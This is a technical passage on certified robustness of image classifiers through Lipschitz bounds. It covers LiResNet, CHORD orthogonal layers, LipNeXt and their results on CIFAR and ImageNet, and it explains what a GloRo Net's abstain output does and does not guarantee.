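A one-dimensional example with a single channel shows the difference. Suppose Conv has the kernel (0.1, −0.5, 0.2), so that each output is 0.1 times the left neighbour, minus 0.5 times the value itself, plus 0.2 times the right neighbour. On a long signal that alternates between 1 and −1, every output is −0.8 times the input, and no other signal is scaled by a larger factor. K_g is therefore 0.8 and the usual bound is 1.8. The merged kernel is (0.1, 0.5, 0.2), which multiplies the alternating signal by only 0.2. It scales a constant signal the most, by 0.8, which is the true constant of the block and less than half the usual bound.

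Without activations, a stack of linear blocks would be a single linear function, so LiResNet applies the MinMax activation after each block. The skip path also passes through the activation, but MinMax only reorders values and discards none of them.

Folding does not work for an ordinary residual block, because the activation inside the branch makes it a different matrix in different regions of the input space. Other researchers kept the nonlinear branch and looked for a better way to bound it. The LipLT method in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* starts from the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. It splits ReLU into a linear part with slope ½ and a remainder with Lipschitz constant ½, then merges the linear part with the skip path. For a block x + G·ReLU(Wx), the bound becomes

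‖I + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖.

For the scalar function x − ReLU(x), this gives ½ + ½ = 1, the exact value, while the usual bound gives 2. The method only covers activations that act on one value at a time, so it does not cover MinMax.

*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* instead takes a weighted average of the skip path and the branch. If each has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so does the average. But averaging can also make the block less steep than its bound allows. An equal mix of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 0.71 of its length, so a bound of 1 is again too high. Brau and colleagues describe a third approach, the CPL layer, which uses the same weights twice within a nonlinear branch so that the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

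### Why a disguised convolution trains better

Any linear residual block is equivalent to a plain 3 × 3 convolution, and subtracting the identity from the kernel of any such convolution gives the kernel of an equivalent linear residual block. The two designs can represent the same functions with the same Lipschitz bounds, so the advantage of the residual form must come from training.

Hu and colleagues say that plain convolutional networks often suffer from vanishing gradients as they get deeper. A rough calculation shows how this interacts with a Lipschitz bound. A large square matrix with random Gaussian entries can stretch a vector at most about twice as much as it stretches a typical one. If a network consists of 12 such matrices, each scaled to have norm 1, its Lipschitz bound is 1, but a typical change in the input shrinks to about 1/4,096 of its size. With 18 layers, it shrinks to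 about 1/262,000. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation. The network therefore begins training with logit differences that are tiny relative to its bound, and with hardly any gradient to enlarge them.

A linear residual block with a small branch starts close to the identity, so it scales almost every direction by about 1. Signals and gradients therefore pass through at nearly full size, and the Lipschitz bound stays close to the network's actual Lipschitz constant. During training, each layer only has to learn how its output should differ from its input.

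### The 2023 network

A LiResNet has four parts. The stem converts the image into a 16 × 16 grid of feature vectors. The backbone transforms this grid without changing its size. The neck condenses the grid into one long vector, from which the head computes the logits. The name 12L588W means the backbone has 12 blocks and a width of 588 channels. The table shows how this network processes a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, with parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes.

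| Part | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | 14 × 14 convolution applied to non-overlapping patches, then MinMax | 0.3 million |
| Backbone | 12 linear residual blocks, each followed by MinMax | 37.3 million |
| Neck | 4 × 4 convolution that reduces the grid to 4 × 4, then MinMax and a dense layer with 4,096 outputs | 44.1 million |
| Head | Linear layer with 1,000 outputs | 4.1 million |

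The total is 86 million, as Hu and colleagues report. This count assumes that the convolution in the neck has 588 output channels. Their appendix gives it twice as many, but that would bring the total to about 130 million.

The width of 588 equals the number of values in a patch (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), so the stem can pass on all the information in the image. For the smaller images of CIFAR and Tiny-ImageNet, the stem uses overlapping patches and smaller steps so that the backbone receives a 16 × 16 grid on every data set.

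Ordinary residual networks rely on normalisation layers, which LiResNet leaves out. Hu and colleagues borrowed two techniques from research on networks of this type, which change the block to

y = x + (1/√L) · β · Conv(x),

where L is the number of blocks and β is a learnable multiplier for each channel. The factor 1/√L stops the signal from growing with depth. If each branch adds a vector perpendicular to its input and s times as long, one block multiplies the squared length by 1 + s². With the factor, this becomes 1 + s²/L, and the product over L blocks never exceeds e to the power s², however deep the network is. For 12 blocks the factor is 0.29. Both multipliers are linear, so they fold into the merged kernel as well.

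The head scales each class's weight vector to length 1, so the distance ‖w_j − w_i‖ in the margin constant depends only on the angle between the two vectors and is at most 2. K_h is the product of the norms of the stem, the merged blocks and the two layers of the neck.

### Six, twelve and eighteen blocks

To test whether the linear branch was responsible for the gains, Hu and colleagues trained three types of backbone with the same stem, neck, head and EMMA loss. One used plain convolutions, another used ordinary residual blocks with two convolutions and a MinMax activation in each branch, and the third used linear residual blocks. All had 256 channels. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255.

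| Blocks | Plain: clean | Plain: VRA | Ordinary residual: clean | Ordinary residual: VRA | Linear residual: clean | Linear residual: VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 77.9% | 64.0% | 74.2% | 60.3% | 79.9% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 72.5% | 59.2% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 80.4% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | did not converge | 73.9% | 60.1% | 81.0% | 66.6% |

At six blocks, the plain network is only 1.5 points behind the linear residual one, because its bound is just as tight and it is still shallow enough to train. At 12 blocks it loses almost five points, and at 18 it no longer trains. The ordinary residual network has skip paths that keep it trainable at every depth, but its bound is loose, and its VRA stays at about 60% even though each block has twice as many convolutions as a linear one. The linear residual network has both a tight bound and skip paths, and it is the only one of the three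 that improves with depth.

The order is the same on CIFAR-100. The linear network rises from 37.2% to 38.0% between 6 and 18 blocks, the ordinary residual network stays at about 33.5%, and the plain one falls from 36.5% to 35.0% before failing to converge. The first version of the paper reported this experiment with weaker data augmentation and a different optimiser. Its VRAs were mostly lower but followed the same pattern, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

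Hu and colleagues also plotted VRA at various depths for LiResNet and for networks built from BCOP, Cayley and SOC layers. (SOC is another method that constructs convolutions with a Lipschitz constant of 1.) VRA fell beyond a certain depth for the other methods. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because the other methods' results came from their original papers, which used different training settings.

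### Where the gains stop

Further blocks helped less and less. At a width of 256, the VRAs for deeper LiResNets were as follows.

| Blocks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 65.5% | 37.2% | 29.8% |
| 12 | 66.3% | 37.8% | 30.3% |
| 18 | 66.6% | 38.0% | 30.6% |
| 24 | 66.8% | 38.2% | 30.7% |
| 30 | 66.9% | 38.4% | 30.6% |
| 36 | 66.9% | 38.3% | 30.4% |

Most of the gain from added depth comes before block 18. On the two CIFAR datasets the curve flattens by about 30 blocks, and on Tiny-ImageNet it peaks at 24 and then falls slightly. Increasing depth sixfold adds 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

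Widening the networks brought similar gains. With 12 blocks, going from 64 to 512 channels raised VRA from 64.6% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10, from 36.5% to 38.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.7% to 30.6% on Tiny-ImageNet. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in the backbone, and the last doubling added only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, also judge that gains from larger certified networks of this period "plateau quickly".

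With the linear block, adding depth therefore no longer hurt accuracy, but it didn't reliably improve it. Even the best network here misclassifies or fails to certify a third of CIFAR-10 test images, at a radius that allows only perturbations too small for a person to notice.

### ImageNet

On ImageNet, the 12L588W network reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% VRA at ε = 36/255, so it certified more than three quarters of its correct predictions. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be 0.1% accurate.

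Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Randomized smoothing still certifies more ImageNet images at the same radius, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, but at 100,000 passes per image it would need five billion passes for the validation set.

The training took a lot of computation but was within reach of a university group. Hu and colleagues used eight A100 graphics cards for 400 epochs. *LipNeXt* reports a later test on eight of the newer H100 cards, in which a LiResNet took 5.3 minutes per epoch, or about 35 hours for 400 epochs. That test had to use 32-bit arithmetic because the power-method training occasionally overflowed in the 16-bit format that large models normally use.

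No other deterministic method had an ImageNet result. Hu and colleagues write that the rival methods could in theory be trained on ImageNet, but that they themselves lacked the resources to train these methods to convergence. Networks with orthogonalised convolutions, such as BCOP, Cayley and SOC, do not easily fit into memory with 224 × 224 pixel images, and local Lipschitz bounds take too much time and memory. The result therefore shows that GloRo training needed little enough time and memory to reach ImageNet first, but not how accurate the rivals would have been with more hardware. Some later networks with orthogonal layers exceeded 35.0%.

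At the larger radius of 1, the results were much weaker. The first version of the paper reports 23.0% clean accuracy, 18.8% accuracy under attack and 14.2% VRA for a network with 18 blocks and 588 channels. (*LipNeXt* lists 18.8% as the clean accuracy of this result, apparently copying the wrong column.)

Part of the difficulty is the number of classes. Hu and colleagues put the 1,000 classes in random order, trained a separate GloRo Net on the first 100, 200 and so on up to all 1,000, and measured each at ε = 1. They also trained ordinary networks with the same architecture. From 100 classes to 1,000, the ordinary network's clean accuracy fell by about 10 points, while the GloRo Net's clean accuracy and VRA each fell by about 30.

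They suggest that a network has more trouble keeping every pair of classes 2ε apart when there are more boundaries to push away from the data. ImageNet's labels may make this worse, because some are wrong and many photographs contain several objects but have only one label. A network that must keep a single label under every perturbation has to ignore the other objects or abstain. If this explanation is right, better bounds alone would not close the gap, and the task would have to allow more than one answer.

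### Why attention resisted the method

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, also classify images well. They cut an image into patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. Attention blocks mix information between tokens, feed-forward blocks process each token separately, and layer normalisation rescales the tokens in between. Each of these parts makes it harder to bound the network's Lipschitz constant.

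Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, after multiplying them by learned matrices. The weights come from the dot products between tokens, so the input multiplies itself. Brau and colleagues explain that this product makes the output's rate of change unbounded. Consider two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, with every learned weight equal to 1. The new value of the first token is

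(exp(a²)·a + exp(ab)·b) / (exp(a²) + exp(ab)).

At a = 0, its slope with respect to a is ½ + b²/4. This is 1.5 for b = 2, 25.5 for b = 10 and about 2,500 for b = 100, so no constant K bounds the slope at every input.

Layer normalisation divides a token by the standard deviation of its values, which amplifies changes without limit as those values approach one another. Leaving it out can seriously reduce a transformer's accuracy. The feed-forward block has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it is an ordinary residual block with the loose 1 + K_g bound.

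Hu and colleagues built transformer-like networks with Lipschitz substitutes for standard components and trained them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced attention with either OLSA, a modified attention with a bounded Lipschitz constant, or a spatial MLP, which mixes patches using learned weights that do not depend on the image. In some versions they also replaced the feed-forward block with a linear residual one.

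| Mixing between patches | Feed-forward block | CIFAR-10 VRA | CIFAR-100 VRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | Ordinary | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Spatial MLP | Ordinary | 62.6% | 33.7% |
| Spatial MLP | Linear residual | 63.3% | 36.5% |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 256 channels | – | 66.3% | 37.8% |

The paper's table lists the LiResNet at 66.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.3% on CIFAR-100, but its comparison of widths lists those figures for the 512-channel network. The best transformer variant is 3.0 points behind the 256-channel network on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points behind it on CIFAR-100.

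The scores fall as the network becomes more like a real transformer. Replacing fixed mixing weights with OLSA lowered scores by 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. The linear feed-forward block raised them by 0.7 and 2.8 points, further evidence that the looseness of 1 + K_g hurts performance. Hu and colleagues conclude that the existing Lipschitz substitutes for attention do not have tight enough bounds.

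Another substitute scores pairs of tokens by their squared distance instead of their dot product. This makes attention Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of an image. It uses a convolutional architecture rather than an attention-based one because standard attention is not Lipschitz. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

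## Larger networks from 2024 to 2026: orthogonal layers, generated data and billions of parameters

By 2023, adding blocks or channels to a LiResNet no longer raised its VRA much. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) attributed this to underfitting. Even a LiResNet with a dozen blocks and 512 channels could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, which ordinary networks memorise easily.

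A network with many parameters can still underfit if training keeps its Lipschitz constant low, because this limits the functions it can represent. Hu and his co-authors also cite theoretical results that robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification. They suspect that stacking identical blocks is a poor way to add capacity, since the looseness in each block's bound multiplies. They did not test this explanation directly, but it led them to try other kinds of layer.

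### Eight dense layers

They started from a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels. Spatial MLPs, already tried as a substitute for attention, raised or lowered its VRA by at most 0.3 points. Dense layers, which connect every input value to every output value, worked much better. The table shows the VRA at ε = 36/255 after each change they kept was added to the previous ones.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
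|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense layers before the head | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal weights in the neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Orthogonal residual weights in the eight dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better use of generated images | 78.1% | 50.1% |

The eight dense layers have 2,048 neurons each and about 34 million weights in total, more than the 28 million in the backbone. They add less than 1% to the multiplications in a forward pass, because a dense layer uses each weight once, while a convolution reuses its weights at all 256 grid positions. Large dense layers tend to overfit in ordinary training, but Hu and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz bound prevents this. Sixteen dense layers were only 0.3 to 0.4 points better than eight, so the gains from adding dense layers also level off quickly.

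### The CHORD layer

A matrix W is orthogonal if WWᵀ = I, where Wᵀ is its transpose. A square orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing the distance between any two points, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. A layer that uses such a matrix doesn't need the power method to estimate this constant.

Training does not keep weights orthogonal by itself. CHORD, short for Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense layer, therefore learns an unrestricted matrix V and converts it into an orthogonal one each time the network runs:

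1. Add the identity to get A = I + V.
2. Compute AAᵀ and find the lower triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = AAᵀ. This is the Cholesky decomposition.
3. Use W = L⁻¹A as the layer's weights.

The result is orthogonal because

WWᵀ = L⁻¹ · AAᵀ · (L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹ · LLᵀ · (Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I.

Suppose V has rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), so that A has rows (3, 4) and (1, 3). Then AAᵀ has rows (25, 15) and (15, 10), and L has rows (5, 0) and (3, 1). Solving LW = A row by row gives (0.6, 0.8) and then (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). This is the Gram–Schmidt process, which scales the first row to length 1, then subtracts from each later row its projection onto the earlier rows and scales the result to length 1. The matrix A stretches some vectors to 5.85 times their length and shrinks others to 0.85 times, but W leaves every length unchanged.

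Adding the identity in step 1 makes a stack of eight such layers easy to train from the start, as it does in the LiResNet block. The neck has layers with fewer outputs than inputs. The Cholesky step still gives these layers WWᵀ = I and a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues note that such a matrix sends some input directions to zero, so it cannot preserve every distance.

Hu and colleagues compared CHORD with six other ways of controlling the dense layers, keeping the rest of the network and the data the same. CHORD reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 50.1% on CIFAR-100. Ordinary dense layers with GloRo's power-method regularisation reached 77.0% and 48.2%. The matrix exponential, another way to get orthogonal weights, matched CHORD on CIFAR-10 but took 51.2 seconds per epoch, compared with 32.4 for CHORD.

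The convolutions kept GloRo regularisation. Orthogonalising a convolution means transforming the feature maps into the frequency domain and back, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Hu's group also expects the power method to work better on convolutions than on large dense layers, where it needs more iterations to give a reliable gradient.

### Images from a generator

The last row of the ablation is for a new procedure for training on images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The 70.0% baseline already used such images, but the new procedure changed the generator, the selection of images and the proportion of generated images in each batch.

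| Generator | Least convincing 20% removed | Real to generated | CIFAR-10 VRA | CIFAR-100 VRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| IDDPM (older) | No | 1:1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM (older) | Yes | 1:1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM (newer) | No | 1:1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM (newer) | Yes | 1:1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM (newer) | Yes | 1:2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM (newer) | Yes | 1:3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
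| EDM (newer) | Yes | 0:1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Hu and colleagues chose which generated images to remove by scoring each one with the probability that an ordinary classifier gave to its intended label. Removal helped more on CIFAR-100, where the generator more often produces images that don't match their labels. This step brought in outside data, because the classifier had been pre-trained on 940 million photographs, while the generators learned only from each data set's own training images.

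Hu's group thinks generated images help because they are easier to classify, not because they are better. A certified network uses much of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to a decision boundary, so a batch with fewer of these leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. As evidence, the group reports that training accuracy rises faster on generated images.

Another possible explanation is that the CHORD network is large enough to overfit the real images, and so gains more from generated ones. Images from the older generator raised the 2023 LiResNet's VRA on CIFAR-10 by 3.1 points, from 66.9% to 70.0%, and the CHORD network's by 6.4 points, from 69.2% to 75.6%. Without generated images, the new layers raised VRA by only 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100. However, the CHORD network also trained at a larger maximum radius, 108/255 instead of 72/255, which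 may have reduced its accuracy somewhat at 36/255.

The gains from extra data are unlikely to continue indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

### How close the bounds came

At a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the finished CHORD LiResNet had a VRA of 78.1% and an accuracy of 82.3% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. Its true robust accuracy lies between these figures, a range of 4.2 points. The range was 10.8 points for the 2021 GloRo Net, although with a different attack. At 108/255, the CHORD network's figures are 53.5% and 69.6%, so the certificates are much less conclusive at larger radii.

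Randomized smoothing remained ahead. Hu and colleagues trained networks for four radii on CIFAR-10 and listed published smoothing results beside them.

| ε | CHORD LiResNet | First smoothing results (2019) | Best smoothing result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 52.2% | 43.0% | 65.5% |
| 0.75 | 41.7% | 32.0% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 35.1% | 22.0% | 39.8% |

On ImageNet, the CHORD network was trained with two million generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 45.6% to 49.0%, and VRA at 36/255 rose 3.3 points, from 35.0% to 38.3%. No ablation separates the effect of the layers from that of the data. Adding generated images raised the VRA of BRONet, a rival design, from 37.6% to 40.7%, so data alone can account for a gain of about this size.

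*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* introduces BRONet. Its layers are orthogonal because they reflect their input, reversing some directions and leaving the others unchanged. The paper also compares seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant of a backbone, all with generated data. The seven results on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, with GloRo-style regularisation at 78.1%, so the choice of method mattered less than the data.

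### Weights that stay orthogonal

CHORD has to orthogonalise its weights on every training step and backpropagate through that calculation. *LipNeXt*, published by Hu and colleagues in January 2026, removes the calculation. Its weights start orthogonal, and each update moves them from one orthogonal matrix to another.

The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, called a manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step follows a straight line and leaves the surface. LipNeXt instead removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface and converts the rest into an antisymmetric matrix A, one for which Aᵀ = −A. It then multiplies the weights by

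exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

This factor is always orthogonal, since exp(A) · exp(A)ᵀ = exp(A) · exp(−A) = I. In two dimensions it is a rotation by a small angle.

Large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of the series can replace the exact exponential, which would be slow to compute. LipNeXt stops at A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, and adds terms for larger steps. In two dimensions, stopping at A²/2 when the norm is 0.05 lengthens a vector by about 2 parts in 10 million. A thousand such errors could add up to 0.02%, so the program resets every weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after each epoch.

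A second stabiliser periodically moves the weights halfway back towards their earlier values. Averaging two orthogonal matrices would break orthogonality, so LipNeXt applies half of the accumulated rotation to the earlier matrix. On CIFAR-10, leaving out either the reset or this step lowered VRA by 0.8 to 0.9 points.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

This kind of update works on matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. To move information between grid positions, it shifts a sixteenth of the channels one position up, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right, and leaves the rest in place. Values pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves the distance between any two inputs.

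A theorem in the paper explains why shifts are the natural choice. Among convolutions that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, only those whose kernel has a single non-zero value, 1 or −1, preserve all distances. On a grid much larger than the kernel, a short argument shows why. A distance-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If the kernel is (a, b, c), a shift by two positions leaves only a and c overlapping, so a·c = 0, and a shift by one position then rules out a second non-zero value. (The printed proof uses only the conditions that the values sum to 1 or −1 and that their squares sum to 1. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) meets both, so the proof needs the extra step.)

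Each block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix R, applies the shifts, rotates back with Rᵀ, and multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M. Because of R, successive blocks shift different mixtures of channels. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would be MinMax in rotated coordinates. After the last block, the network replaces each channel's grid of values with its ℓ2 norm. Each of these steps has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

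On CIFAR-10, a 32-block network had a VRA of 73.2% with a quarter of its channels shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted and 53.6% with none. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel loses information about where things are in the image.

By now, networks could have too much capacity for small data sets, the reverse of the problem in 2023. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR but lowered VRA, which Hu's group attributes to overfitting. With generated images, doubling the network from 256 million to 512 million parameters raised VRA from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

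### ImageNet in 2026

The ImageNet versions of LipNeXt have 32 blocks. The two matrices in each block add up to about 1 billion parameters across all blocks with 4,096 channels, and about 2 billion with 5,792 channels. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. The table compares the ImageNet versions with the earlier networks.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | 36/255: clean | 36/255: VRA | ε = 1: clean | ε = 1: VRA |
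|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 83 million | Yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The LiResNet figures are the originally published ones. *LipNeXt* gives its size as 51 million parameters. At ε = 1 the LiResNet had 18 blocks instead of 12.)

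The LipNeXt paper claims gains of 8 points at ε = 1 and 3 points at ε = 36/255. The 8-point gain is correct, but the only earlier result in the table for ε = 1 is the 2023 LiResNet. The 3-point gain is over the CHORD LiResNet. LipNeXt's lead over BRONet with generated images, which is in the same table, is 0.5 points. LipNeXt did not use generated images, but it has about 23 times as many parameters.

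LipNeXt's 41.2% and 22.4% appear to be the highest deterministic VRAs published for ImageNet as of October 2026. LipNeXt still misclassifies or fails to certify more than half of the validation images at the smaller radius and more than three quarters at the larger one.

Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as non-saturating. In their tests on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1, widening the network raised VRA from 22.9% to 30.0%, with each doubling of the parameters adding 1.6 to 2.0 points. Each gain therefore took twice as many added parameters as the one before. Depth helped only up to 64 blocks, and at a fixed size of 1 billion parameters, 32 blocks worked best. On all 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at ε = 1 and 0.9 at ε = 36/255.

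Clean accuracy grew faster than VRA. The 2023 LiResNet certified 77% of its correct predictions at radius 36/255, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 72%. The larger networks classify many more images correctly, including many that lie too close to a decision boundary to certify.

The 2-billion-parameter network trained quickly for its size, taking 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 graphics cards, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt can use 16-bit arithmetic, although Brau and colleagues warn that reduced precision affects whether the Lipschitz constant is valid.

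### The abstain logit when every layer has constant 1

In LipNeXt, the factor K_h that all the margin constants share is 1, so the abstain logit reduces to

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [ y_i + ‖w_j − w_i‖ · ε ].

Only the last layer's weight vectors remain in the constants. In the CHORD LiResNet, K_h is still the product of the convolutions' norms, because those layers are regularised rather than orthogonal.

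If all the weight vectors had length 1 and were orthogonal to one another, every margin constant would be √2. The abstain logit would then be the second-highest logit plus √2·ε, which is how Brau and colleagues present GloRo with L = 1.

With K_h fixed, training can improve the certificates only by enlarging the margins or by bringing the last layer's weight vectors closer together.

Neither *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* nor *LipNeXt* describes an extra output ⊥ for abstaining. The first certifies a prediction when its margin exceeds √2·Kε, where K bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. LipNeXt computes a radius for each rival class and takes the smallest, and it trains with the EMMA loss, which also does without ⊥. The published VRAs would be the same with an abstain class that used the same constants, and appending y_⊥ to the logits would make such a network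 refuse uncertified inputs without retraining.

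## What a refusal guarantees

Local robustness is a property of the underlying network at a single input, and no useful classifier has it at every input. A network that can abstain can have a similar property at every input, which Leino and colleagues call global robustness.

Call two outputs compatible if they are the same class or if at least one of them is ⊥. A classifier G is ε-globally-robust if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂,

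‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε implies that G(x₁) and G(x₂) are compatible.

Two inputs within ε of each other never receive different classes, though the network may refuse either or both. As an input gradually changes from a 4 to a 9, an ordinary classifier has to jump from one class to another at some point, which breaks this rule. A GloRo Net can go from 4 to a refusal (⊥) and later from ⊥ to 9. Both changes are allowed, but the region of refusals between 4 and 9 has to be more than ε wide, because an input classified as 4 can't be within ε of one classified as 9.

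A network that refuses every input is globally robust at any ε. The property is therefore only useful together with accuracy.

### The midpoint proof

Leino and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a GloRo Net built with radius ε/2 is ε-globally-robust. The proof applies the midpoint argument from the lemma for Theorem 3 to any two inputs at most ε apart.

1. If the network refuses either input, the outputs are compatible and there is nothing to prove.
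2. Otherwise it answers c₁ at x₁ and c₂ at x₂. Let x′ be the midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most ε/2 from each of them.
3. By Theorem 1, the answer at x₁ certifies that the underlying network F predicts c₁ everywhere within ε/2 of x₁. So F(x′) = c₁.
4. In the same way, the answer at x₂ certifies that F(x′) = c₂.
5. F predicts only one class at x′, so c₁ = c₂.

The midpoint of two digital images may have fractional brightness values that no image file can store, but this doesn't matter because the Lipschitz constants hold for every list of numbers. If the network also answers on ties, as in Hu and colleagues' convention, the theorem covers only inputs strictly closer than ε.

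When a GloRo Net built with radius ε answers at a point, the underlying network makes the same prediction everywhere within ε of that point. At every point within 2ε, the GloRo Net therefore either gives the same answer or refuses, which makes it 2ε-globally-robust.

### A classifier of one number

Let the input be a single number x, with logits x/2 for the class "positive" and −x/2 for "negative". The underlying network predicts the sign of x. The margin between the logits is |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With a radius of 0.5, the abstain logit is the lower logit plus 0.5. The network therefore answers "positive" above 0.5 and "negative" below −0.5, and it refuses everything from −0.5 to 0.5.

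The refused strip has width 1, twice the radius, so two inputs with opposite answers are more than 1 apart. The factor of two cannot be larger here, since 0.51 and −0.51 get opposite answers but are only 1.02 apart. The table shows what happens when an attacker changes the input.

| Original x | Output | Changed x | Size of change | Underlying prediction after the change | Output after the change |
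|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | positive | 0.6 | 0.3 | positive | positive |
| 0.9 | positive | 0.4 | 0.5 | positive | ⊥ |
| 0.9 | positive | −0.1 | 1.0 | negative | ⊥ |
| 0.9 | positive | −0.6 | 1.5 | negative | negative |
| 0.2 | ⊥ | −0.2 | 0.4 | negative | ⊥ |
| 0.2 | ⊥ | −0.6 | 0.8 | negative | negative |

The network answers the input 0.9, and no change of size 1 or less can make it answer "negative". A change of 1.0 flips the underlying prediction, but the changed input falls in the refused strip. An attacker can still turn the answer into a refusal.

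The input 0.2 has less protection because the network refuses it. A change of 0.8 can lead to a certified "negative", although the underlying network predicts "positive" for 0.2. When the network refuses the original input, the guarantee covers only changes of at most ε. If such a change leads to an input that the network answers, the answer matches the underlying network's prediction for the original.

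The last row also shows that an attacked input can still be certified. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) therefore argues that certificates do not help tell clean inputs from attacked ones, and that users who don't realise this may get a false sense of security. The objection is right about attacks larger than the certified radius, and a user who receives an image cannot tell how much someone has changed it. It matters less for attacks within the radius, because a certified answer then matches the underlying prediction for the clean input.

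### What ⊥ means

A refusal means only that the network could not certify its prediction at radius ε. Leino and colleagues' wording can suggest more, since they describe ⊥ as a signal that a "violation" has occurred and write that ideally only points off the data manifold (the region where real inputs lie) would receive it.

A refusal is not evidence of an attack. The abstain logit depends on the logits at the current input and the network's Lipschitz constants, and neither shows whether the input was altered. The classifier of one number refuses 0.3 whether that value is original or altered. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, the 2021 GloRo Net refused at least 34.2% of the test images (the gap between its clean accuracy and its VRA), all of them unaltered.

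A refusal also doesn't show that the input is unlike the training data. Refused MNIST test images come from the same source as the training images. A network can also answer inputs that look nothing like its training data. If every training example of the one-number classifier lay between −2 and 2, it would still answer "positive" at x = 1,000, with a safe radius of 1,000. Whether a network refuses depends on the input's distance to a decision boundary, and an input can be far from every boundary and also far from all the data.

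A GloRo Net can refuse an input even when it is confident in its prediction, so a refusal does not mean that the network is unsure. Some classifiers do abstain for that reason. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) studies a two-class problem in which the classifier abstains when it has low confidence in its prediction. A GloRo Net answers only when its margin exceeds εK, and the softmax probability, the usual measure of confidence, does not depend on K. At ε = 0.5, a two-class network with a margin of 10 and a margin constant K of 25 gives its prediction a probability of 99.995% but refuses, because the margin is below 12.5. If the margin is 0.2 and K is 0.3, the probability is only 55%, but the network answers because the margin is above 0.15.

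Within a single network, the misreading of a refusal as a sign of low confidence is closer to the truth. The margin constants are the same for every input, so the refused inputs tend to be those with small margins, where confidence is also low.

### Refusals caused by a loose bound

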